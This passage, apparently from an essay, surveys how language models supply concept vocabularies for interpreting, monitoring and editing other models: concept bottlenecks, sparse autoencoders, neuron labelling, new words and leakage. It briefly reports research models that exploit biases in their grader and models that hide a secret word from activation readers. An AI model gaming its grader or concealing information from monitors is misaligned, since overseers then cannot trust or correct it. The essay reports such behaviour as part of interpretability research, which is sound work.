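# Who chooses the concepts when one model supplies the vocabulary for inspecting or editing another

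## How one model comes to supply the concepts for another

A concept vocabulary is a list of named concepts that people use to describe, monitor or change an AI model. Domain experts used to write these lists, but since about 2022 a second AI model has often written them. That model, or a third one, may also attach the names to parts of the model being studied and check whether they fit. The *supplying model* proposes, names or labels the concepts, and people use them to examine or edit the *inspected model*.

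In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each of 200 bird species. After filtering, 211 phrases remained, including "a red head" and "a rosy breast". The researchers then rebuilt an image classifier so that every decision about species passed through scores for those phrases. The classifier therefore explains why it chose the red-headed woodpecker in GPT-3's words, and anyone who wants to correct the classifier can adjust the 211 scores and their weights. The photographs came with 312 human-annotated attributes, which the researchers deliberately ignored to show that the method could work without them. The classifier reached 74.3% accuracy, close to the 76.7% of an ordinary network. But if two species differ in a marking that GPT-3 never listed, the classifier's explanations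 can't mention it and users can't correct for it by name.

### What a name attaches to

A neural network turns its input into a series of long lists of numbers, called activations, with one list per layer. A neuron is a single entry in a list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* why single neurons make poor units of meaning. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so one neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction for a concept is a vector *v* whose dot product with a layer's activations *h*, written *h·v*, rises when the concept is present.

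A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a concept from *h*. A successful probe shows that *h* contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. Steering changes the output by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the same kind of direction a linear probe learns and α sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to subtract the average activity on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

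Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone naming a concept first. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild *h* as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary, with only a few weights above zero at a time. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and it has no label until a person or a model reads the passages that activate it and writes one.

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its prediction as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps an input *x* to scores for a fixed set of concepts and *f* computes the answer from those scores alone. People specified the concepts in that paper, which were 10 clinical variables that radiologists grade on knee X-rays and 112 bird attributes. An intervention overwrites a score and reruns *f*. Oikarinen and colleagues' classifier mislabeled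 an image of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. When they changed the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, the classifier correctly answered "strainer". Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes only the model's estimate of a concept, and that its results are meaningful only to the extent that the score tracks the named concept. Scores can also carry information beyond their names, which is called leakage. In looser designs, part of the computation, called the residual, bypasses the listed concepts.

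### Five choices and who makes them

The bird classifier's pipeline keeps five choices fairly separate, so it is a good place to see who makes each.

GPT-3 generated the candidate concepts. The researchers wrote the prompts, gave two worked examples of the output they wanted, and ran each prompt twice to reduce variance. One example described a goldfish, with entries such as "bright orange color" and "a small, round body". When the researchers then asked about a scuba diver, GPT-3 returned entries such as "flippers" and "a diving tank".

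The researchers set the thresholds for filtering and merging phrases, mainly by trial and error, and two text encoders measured how close the phrases were. The researchers deleted any phrase that was longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name (since "a cat" does not explain "cat"), or too close to another phrase on the list. Closeness was the cosine between embeddings, and the cut-offs were 0.85 for class names and 0.9 for other phrases.

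CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, labelled the examples by scoring every training image against every phrase. No person labelled the photographs for features such as whether a bird had a red head. Phrases that matched the images poorly, according to CLIP's scores, were dropped.

The researchers then trained one new unit per phrase so that its activity over the training images followed CLIP's scores for that phrase. They measured the match by standardising both sets of numbers, cubing every entry so that strong responses counted most, and taking the cosine. They removed any unit that scored below 0.45 on held-out images.

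That last filtering step also evaluates the result, and it keeps only units that agree with CLIP, the model that labelled the examples. Task accuracy provided a second check, and human raters later judged how well each unit's name fitted the images that activated it most. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that most work of this kind focuses mainly on task accuracy and much less on the quality of the concepts.

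### Four forms of machine-supplied vocabulary

Prompting a language model for a list of concepts goes back to November 2022. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, used a smaller language model to cut them into short phrases, picked a subset by formula and had CLIP score the images. They also set the starting weights of the final layer from GPT-3's pairing of phrases with classes, so GPT-3 supplied both the concepts and a first guess at which classes each one counted toward. Recent papers still follow much of this recipe. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses two of the 2023 prompts and several of the filters, with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), GPT-4o proposes concepts for chest X-rays, and a medical version of CLIP filters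 them and labels the images. People can also contribute concepts. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), human annotators start a list for film reviews with Acting, Storyline, Emotional Arousal and Cinematography, and ChatGPT extends it and fills in missing labels.

In a second form, the variable exists before it is named. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues began this in May 2023 with all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short label. Then, given only the label and a text, it predicted the neuron's activity on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. When announcing the work, OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may represent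 several concepts, or one that people have no word for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reported high error rates even among the most confident labels.

Researchers soon applied the method to sparse autoencoder features. EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Researchers now use labels of this kind to build other vocabularies. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that AxBench, a benchmark for steering, drew its 500 concepts at random from the inventory of Gemma Scope, a released collection of sparse autoencoders. A later set drew about 16,000 concepts from the same inventory, so any concept missing from the inventory is missing from both sets.

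In other cases, a model writes contrasting examples that define a probe or a steering direction. In *Steering by Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 receives the name of a concept and writes text openings, each with one continuation that shows the concept and one that does not. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a simpler method. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplies 100 subjects, a template turns them into pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and the average difference in activity becomes the direction for emotion. A person chooses the word "emotion", but the direction can only capture what differs within the pairs. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini picks the concept pairs itself and writes ten sentences for each side.

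In the most recent form, a language model receives another model's activations and describes them in free text, without a list of concepts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples from three sources: questions about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), seven yes-or-no classification tasks, and prediction of neighbouring text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. They rewarded the first model when the rebuilt activation was close to the original.

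According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), natural language autoencoders replace the learned dictionary with ordinary English. This removes the fixed list of concepts, but another model still supplies the vocabulary. The first stage of training used summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and their style of short paragraphs under bold topic headings persisted to the end of training. It seems fair to suspect that a preference for some topics could persist in the same way, though a lasting style is not evidence of that.

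Free text is hard to judge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that a reader can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text alone. A description can also identify an activation without giving much information about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a decoder whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

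| Form | Proposes | Filters and merges | Labels examples | Attaches the name | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted list | Language model | Researchers' thresholds, text encoders | Image–text model | Training against those labels | Image–text model, task accuracy |
| Names after discovery | The network's neurons, or the autoencoder's training | Researchers, through dictionary size | The unit's own activity selects passages | Explainer | Scorer |
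| Contrasting examples | Researcher or language model | Format checks | Language model, by writing both sides | Difference of averages, or a probe | Effect on the output |
| Free-text reader | Training questions or summaries | No separate step | Source text or a language model | The reader, as it writes | Rebuilding error, or cases with known answers |

### The faults, and where each begins

An omission is a concept that matters to the inspected model's behaviour but is missing from the vocabulary. The classifier that Oikarinen and colleagues built for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, had 4,505 concepts but still misclassified a barn spider as a European garden spider. They attributed the error to the lack of a sufficient concept. Most omissions occur when the concepts are proposed, but filtering also causes some. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the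 length rule deleted a phrase about legs with two toes pointing forward and two backward. The filter that checks whether concepts are present in the images then removed "legs" and "long legs".

A mislabel is a name that does not match its variable or its examples. Debole and colleagues give the example of a classifier that wrongly detects a "necktie" and uses it to tell male celebrities from female ones, so its stated reason is false even if its answer is right. Mislabels mostly arise when a model labels examples or attaches names. They can also start earlier, as when Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the flower called bird of paradise and got facts about birds.

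A vocabulary has the wrong level of detail when its concepts are too broad or too narrow for the behaviour in question. Bills and colleagues found that many of the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons were too broad. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the opposite problem in a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it. The sparse autoencoder had features for single biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The problem was in the features the autoencoder had learned, so better labels would not have fixed it. When a model is prompted to list concepts, the wrong level of detail usually comes from the wording of the prompt.

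Merged concepts are distinct concepts given the same name. The similarity filter for CIFAR-10 merged "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" into "a large body", although the dataset contains both trucks and horses. Neuron labelling can cause the same problem when a neuron with several unrelated roles gets only one label.

A vocabulary's coverage is skewed when it covers some areas well and others thinly. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* required every abstract concept to have "a clear semantic opposite", which favors concepts like happiness and sadness over ideas without an opposite. This skew comes from the prompt, whereas skew in a sparse autoencoder comes largely from the training text.

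Later steps deal with these faults very unequally. Anyone who holds the list can find a duplicate, by comparing every pair of phrases and deleting one from each close pair. The CIFAR-10 filter caught "a street" beside "a road" in this way. An absent concept leaves nothing to compare. Every filter returns a subset of what it received, CLIP scores only the phrases on the list, and training fits one unit to each of them. The selection formula in *Language in a Bottle* has the same limit even though it contains a term for coverage. From the candidates *S* for a class, it picks the subset *C* that maximises

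α Σ<sub>c∈C</sub> D(c) + β Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> max<sub>c∈C</sub> φ(s, c)

where D(c) is high for a phrase that matches only a few classes, φ is the similarity of two phrases, and α and β set the balance. The second sum is large when every candidate has a close relative in the chosen subset. It measures coverage of what GPT-3 wrote, so a marking that GPT-3 left out cannot lower it.

Task accuracy reveals a large gap in the concept list but not smaller differences. When Oikarinen and colleagues took their bird concepts from ConceptNet, a general knowledge graph with little information on names like "Groove billed Ani", accuracy fell to 2.2%. When they had GPT-3 generate the ImageNet list afresh, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% before, although the concepts behind individual decisions could be quite different. They identified the missing spider concept by inspecting wrong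 answers. Fixing it would have required adding a phrase and retraining both the concept units and the final layer, which they did not attempt.

Free-text readers can have the same kind of gap. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it, then trained activation oracles on those models' activity. In the clearest condition, an oracle named the secret of the model it had trained on only 35% of the time. An oracle trained on the original, unaltered model named it 94% of the time, and oracles trained on models with other secrets named it 71% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to say it, but Bersia and Gaintseva knew which word to probe for because they had planted it.

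## Arguments over whose concepts to use

An auditor inspecting an unfamiliar model has no planted word to look for, and researchers disagree about where the concepts should come from. Some would ask a capable language model for concepts and use data to correct its suggestions. Others would extract the concepts from the inspected model itself, coin new words for them, or let domain experts and the people affected by the model's decisions choose them.

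### Proposals from a language model, tested on data

One argument for having a language model propose concepts is that there are so many possible ones. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, point out that no list written in advance can include every concept relevant to a prediction such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Even "smoking status" has narrower versions, such as "has quit smoking", and broader ones, such as "substance use". Experts can't label every record for all of these. A long list from a language model also takes a lot of labeling, and if it lacks an important concept, it can mislead users about which of the others matter.

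Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list and revises it. It holds a fixed number of concepts, between four and ten in most of their tests, each phrased as a question such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" At each step it drops one concept and splits the training data at random into two parts, *S* and *R*. On *S*, it works out which phrases predict the outcome beyond what the remaining concepts already predict. A language model reads a summary of those phrases, proposes replacements and answers each new question for every record. In the simplest version, the method then replaces the old concept set *c* with the new set *c′* with probability

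min(1, p(y<sub>R</sub> | y<sub>S</sub>, c′) / p(y<sub>R</sub> | y<sub>S</sub>, c))

where y<sub>S</sub> and y<sub>R</sub> are the outcomes in the two parts. A new concept that makes the held-out outcomes more probable always goes in. One that makes them half as probable goes in half the time, which helps the search to leave a poor set behind.

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, this process spends nearly all its time on the concept sets that best predict the outcome, even when the language model's initial guesses are poor or inconsistent. The theorem assumes regularity conditions, and the acceptance step can only accept or reject concepts that the language model proposes.

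In one test they asked GPT-4o-mini for concepts that predict a label *Y*, without revealing that the labels were bird species. Across 37 bird families, the method averaged 68.0% accuracy. A model built on the 312 human-annotated bird attributes reached 65.8%, and one built on 370 concepts from Oikarinen and colleagues reached 55.5%. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap almost entirely, so GPT-4o-mini's concepts did about as well as the human-annotated ones.

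They also worked with a hospital whose existing model ranked a readmitted heart-failure patient above a non-readmitted one 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding four concepts from clinical notes raised this to 64%, with a range of 58% to 70%. Four clinicians gave the new concepts an average relevance rating of 2.5 out of 3, compared with 2.1 or less for concepts from other methods. The hospital could act on one of the new concepts, whether staff had scheduled follow-up appointments.

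The main weakness is that the same language model proposes the questions and answers them. If it consistently misreads "substance dependence" in a way that happens to predict readmission, the concept stays in the model under the wrong name, because testing on held-out data checks only whether the concept is predictive. Feng and colleagues can reply that a person can at least easily check a yes-or-no question against the record. When they showed the bird model a dog wearing rainbow wings and asked about vibrant feathers, the language model gave 0.5, with the explanation that the wings had no feathers.

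But BC-LLM trains a new predictor, which may predict the same outcomes as an existing model in a different way. Its list of concepts may therefore be wrong for someone who wants to know how the existing model reaches its answers.

### Features first, names second

Researchers who prefer to draw concepts from the inspected model argue that a list obtained by prompting a language model is a guess about what the inspected model has learned. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that language models suggested concepts for a collection of skin-lesion images that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch". They add that a model may have learned something its users don't know, which a list written beforehand would hide.

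In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues reversed the usual order by finding features before naming them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of a large, general image collection. They then named each feature with whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words had the CLIP representation closest to the feature's direction.

De Santis and colleagues started instead from a classifier that had already learned the task. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to its activations, showed GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated a feature and ten that did not, and asked it for a short name for the feature. GPT-4.1 then labeled about 1,000 images for whether the named concept was present, and they trained a new bottleneck on those labels. They compared methods under the same limit, requiring five concepts on average to account for 95% of the contributions to a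 class score. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the better of two versions of Rao and colleagues' method.

| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model list, CLIP labels (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Language-model list, object-detector labels | 69.1 | 64.6 | too costly to run |
| CLIP's features, nearest English word (Rao and colleagues) | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
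| The classifier's features, GPT-4.1 names and labels (De Santis and colleagues) | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Original classifier, no bottleneck | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The classifier's own features beat the prompted lists on all three collections. Rao and colleagues' method also starts with features but came last, so starting with features can't by itself explain the result. De Santis and colleagues suspect that a handful of general-purpose CLIP concepts is too few to tell the classes apart.

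The comparison also doesn't separate the source of the concepts from the quality of the labels. New bottleneck units learned their concepts much better with the features-first method than with the object detector (90.0 against 62.0 on birds, on a scale where 50 is chance), but that may be because GPT-4.1 is the better labeller. Accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words and allowed ten or more per decision, accuracy was about the same as with the real concepts, which they attribute to leakage.

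Features still need names, and someone has to choose the available words. Rao and colleagues found two features that were both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the word list, each feature received the correct name. When they removed "bridge", the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of those kinds. A defender can fairly answer that the features existed before they were named, and that a bad name is easier to fix than a missing concept.

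That reply works less well for De Santis and colleagues. They write that "a concept name is only a hypothesis", so they don't use the features directly. But their final bottleneck learns GPT-4.1's judgements about the images, so a mistaken name can carry over into it. In the skin-lesion model, some minor concepts referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting that marked the relevant part of each image.

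It is also unclear how far the features belong to the inspected model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, which reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two auditors could therefore start from the same network and get different vocabularies, even before naming any features.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where a person specifies the concept beforehand from tasks where the aim is to find the concept. Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on the first kind. Across 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. In AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better than autoencoder features did, even though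 the benchmark took its concepts from an autoencoder's inventory. Peng and colleagues attribute these results to the loss of information when an autoencoder reconstructs an activation, and to language models already being good at following instructions.

The second kind of task includes finding out which qualities of a headline attract readers, or what a model represents while it writes a couplet. One such study found a "rabbit" feature active before the model began the line ending in that word, and nobody would have thought to list rabbits beforehand. An unreliable feature also does less harm here than in detection or steering, where it spoils the result. Once the feature has led a researcher to a candidate concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and discard the feature.

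Peng and colleagues concede that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem, and that better methods may eventually make autoencoders competitive at it. If their division holds, autoencoders are reasonable tools for finding concepts people have left out but a poor basis for controls. People who want dependable controls may prefer to choose the named concepts in advance, as the company Guide Labs does with its supervised concept library.

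### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Even the features-first methods end by describing features in ordinary English. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is a mistake. They start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart and many apparent matches are only approximate. When a neuron tracks sentiment fairly well, researchers are tempted to assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript for the machine, reminds them to find out how the two concepts differ.

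One objection is that a long enough description in existing words could express any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true, but reply that people who had to describe a house each time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses, because a description, unlike a word, is too long to combine easily with other words.

Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The rest of the model stays frozen, so prompts without the new word give the same results as before. In the length experiment, they asked Gemma for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits on the test instructions, but many more answers did when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained new word.

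For the diversity experiment, a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different answers to each question, and the new word was trained to call for a later answer in the series. Gemma then had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within 100 tries. Adding the word raised that chance substantially.

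Length and diversity are both human concepts taught to a machine. A third experiment used a concept from the model instead, with a new word for responses that Gemma itself scored as good. Asking for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced effusive prose, and asking for "extremely not good" ones produced refusals. The scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

Researchers later asked models what their new words meant. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, a word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its default behaviour to that of the training examples. When another model condensed Gemma's own descriptions of the words into prompts, the prompts moved it 83% of the way. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", however,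 the figure was only 32%, so the description did not capture all of the word's effect.

Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that called for one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers too. A person who saw "lack" in a list of concepts would probably not take it to mean brevity, although both models responded as if it did.

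The best evidence that machines hold concepts beyond existing human practice comes from chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had looked inside it for concepts that human players use, and found many. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the rest. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse one it had considered, and searched for the sparsest vector *v* satisfying

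v·z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v·z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*

where z<sup>+</sup> and z<sup>−</sup> are the network's activations along the better and worse lines. Such a vector stands for something that the better plan keeps more of.

They then filtered the vectors twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it; this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they kept only vectors they could rebuild more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

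Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward, and each improved. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king enough to justify a queen sacrifice later.

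The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Still, the result makes it plausible that a list written by the world's best players would leave out concepts that AlphaZero uses. It gives less support to the call for new words, because the grandmasters learned from examples without labels.

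Coining words also doesn't settle which concepts deserve them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes that language models can easily make up plausible new words. Choosing what the words should stand for is harder. In the language-model experiments, researchers chose most of the concepts and other models wrote most of the examples. In the chess study, the filters discarded nearly all the concepts, including any that a weaker network couldn't learn quickly. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would judge a word by whether people can communicate something useful with it. That test is workable for words already coined, but it can't identify concepts that still need a word.

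### Experts and the people described

A concept list determines what a measurement counts, so there is a case for giving the choice to people who can explain and answer for it. Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray model used variables that radiologists already grade, so a doctor can check and correct its scores. People whom a model classifies may also know of distinctions that matter to them and that neither the developers nor a language model would think of.

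*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) examines how researchers borrow the word lists they use to measure bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it in a body of text. To measure attitudes to women, a researcher chooses "seed" words for women and for unpleasantness, then calculates how close the two groups' vectors are. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier research on bias, and six took them from psychology and other social sciences.

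Some of the lists contained the prejudices they were meant to detect. One list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom". Other lists, of Black and white surnames, shared "harris" and "robinson", so they barely distinguished the two groups.

The choice of list also changed the results. Antoniak and Mimno took six lists of female words, one beginning "woman, girl, she" and another "baker, counselor, nanny", and measured how close each was to unpleasantness. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography, so a researcher comparing the two genres could reach different conclusions from two lists meant to represent women. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction study, confirmed most of their results.

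All of this also counts against trusting people to write the lists. Researchers picked some of the seeds by hand, crowd workers supplied others, and some came from established psychological tests. Experts miss things too, as the chess world champions did, and as the hospital's data scientists did when BC-LLM suggested features they hadn't considered. None of the seven kinds of source in the survey involved deliberately asking the people a list describes, so the evidence is little help in judging how well those people would do.

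These objections still leave experts a more modest role, which is to judge concepts they may not have thought of themselves. The clinicians who rated BC-LLM's concepts could recognise a useful question that nobody on the data team had asked. Antoniak and Mimno themselves ask researchers to document where their seeds came from and to examine them before each new use, whoever wrote them. But a reviewer who sees only a finished list will find it hard to notice an omission, especially if the list looks sensible.

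### What argument cannot settle

The camps disagree partly because they apply different tests. Feng and colleagues ask whether a concept predicts held-out outcomes, while De Santis and colleagues ask how much accuracy a few concepts can preserve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want a word that gives control over a model's output. A vocabulary could pass any of these tests and still lack the one concept an overseer needs. Reasoning about where concepts come from cannot establish how often that happens.

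Answering that question requires either a proof of what an incomplete list of concepts can and can't support, or an experiment in which someone removes a known concept and sees which checks detect the removal. Neither would settle which distinctions a hospital or a court should care about, and nor would a perfectly accurate account of the model's features, because that depends on what the people concerned value.

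## Formal results on incomplete concept sets

In these proofs, a concept set is complete when the true values of its concepts together determine the answer to the task. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) measures the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the true value of every concept in the set C is known, so it is zero for a complete set. If H(Y|C) > 0, two inputs can match on every concept in the set and still have different answers.

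*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept set C as incomplete when H(Y|C), the uncertainty that remains about Y once the concepts are known, is above zero. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) instead uses I(Y;X|C), the information that the input X adds about Y once the concepts are known. The definitions differ when Y is partly random, because H(Y|C) then stays above zero even if no further concept could help. For someone inspecting a model, Y should be the model's output rather than the correct label, because a concept can cause the model's mistakes even if it is irrelevant to the correct label.

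Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned completeness into a score for a trained model. They measure how strongly an input matches each concept's direction in one layer, train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from those measurements alone, and let the rest of the model finish the prediction. The score is

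η = (best accuracy from the concepts alone − a) / (the model's own accuracy − a)

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means the concepts support predictions as accurate as the model's own, and 0 means they are no better than chance. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to about 88.8% accuracy.

A single missing concept can reduce the completeness score to zero. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model answers yes when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. The full set scores 1. If any one concept is missing, the rest predict the model's answer no better than chance, however many remain, so the score is 0. Yeh and colleagues also warn that ten concepts can each be rated important and still be insufficient together.

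Most omissions cost less than that. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, worked out the cost for a simple case in which all the concepts follow bell curves and the answer depends on a weighted sum of them. The best accuracy anyone can reach from the listed concepts is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S / (N + σ²))

Here S is the signal available from the listed concepts, N is the signal from unlisted concepts that cannot be inferred from the listed ones, and σ² is noise. If S equals N + σ², accuracy is 75%. S includes whatever the listed concepts reveal about the unlisted ones, so omitting a concept that closely tracks the listed ones may barely lower accuracy. Omitting one whose effect opposes theirs lowers accuracy more.

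Parisini and colleagues use that second case to look for omissions. They imagine a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Digging downward shortens both, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept of depth. Their test searches a sparse autoencoder's features for one that relates to two listed concepts in a similarly contradictory way, giving more weight to directions that affect the answer. In a sarcasm detector for headlines, the contradiction between positive and negative sentiment was stronger when they left out sentiment intensity. They found the same pattern in a classifier of gulls and terns. Both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0488), and the researchers had picked omitted concepts that they knew would conflict with the listed ones. The test would miss an omitted concept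 that does not conflict with the listed ones.

### How unlisted information gets through

An omission should cost a concept bottleneck model accuracy, but leakage can make up the loss and so hide the gap in the list.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an extreme example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. None of the images showed a four or a five, so the true concept values were the same for every image and would have allowed only 50% accuracy. With the scores, the second network reached 69%. The "is a 4" score, for example, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. The scoring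 network was not trained on the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward it for passing this information on.

Another of their experiments left out a relevant concept. The answer was yes when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck had scores for only two. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but it depends on the third when they disagree, so someone who knows only their true values is right 75% of the time. The bottleneck model, trained on the concepts and the answer together, was right more than 90% of the time. It ranked a random yes case above a random no case with probability 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of those two concepts.

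The model did this by encoding the third concept in the scores for the other two. Each score predicted the missing concept with a ranking probability of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Each also predicted its own concept at 0.97 or better, so a reviewer checking the accuracy of the concepts and answers would have found nothing wrong. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a spare, unnamed unit to the bottleneck, but it did not reliably learn the missing concept.

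Rounding concept scores to yes or no reduces leakage but does not always eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images at random. The scores for these concepts predicted whether a digit was even with 92% accuracy, and the yes-or-no values predicted it with 78% accuracy.

The same effect can hide the loss of most of the concepts in a vocabulary. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on full and reduced concept lists for photographs of birds and of other animals. The strict model passes on only yes-or-no concept values, while the leaky model represents each concept by a list of numbers, which can also carry other information. The table shows accuracy in percent.

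| | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concept values | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Leaky bottleneck | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |

Removing 76 of the 85 animal concepts lowered the leaky model's performance by less than one percentage point and the strict model's by 24 points. The strict model's developers would have known from that drop that the list was too short.

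### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have been wrong to treat leakage as a defect. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, including those that language models write, and a strict bottleneck that lacks a concept such as "scales" will be poor at recognising reptiles. Few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives. On this view, developers should let the missing information through but control where it goes.

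Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage as benign if it meets two conditions. R denotes the residual, and the model's representation of each concept consists of the part that an intervention overwrites and the rest.

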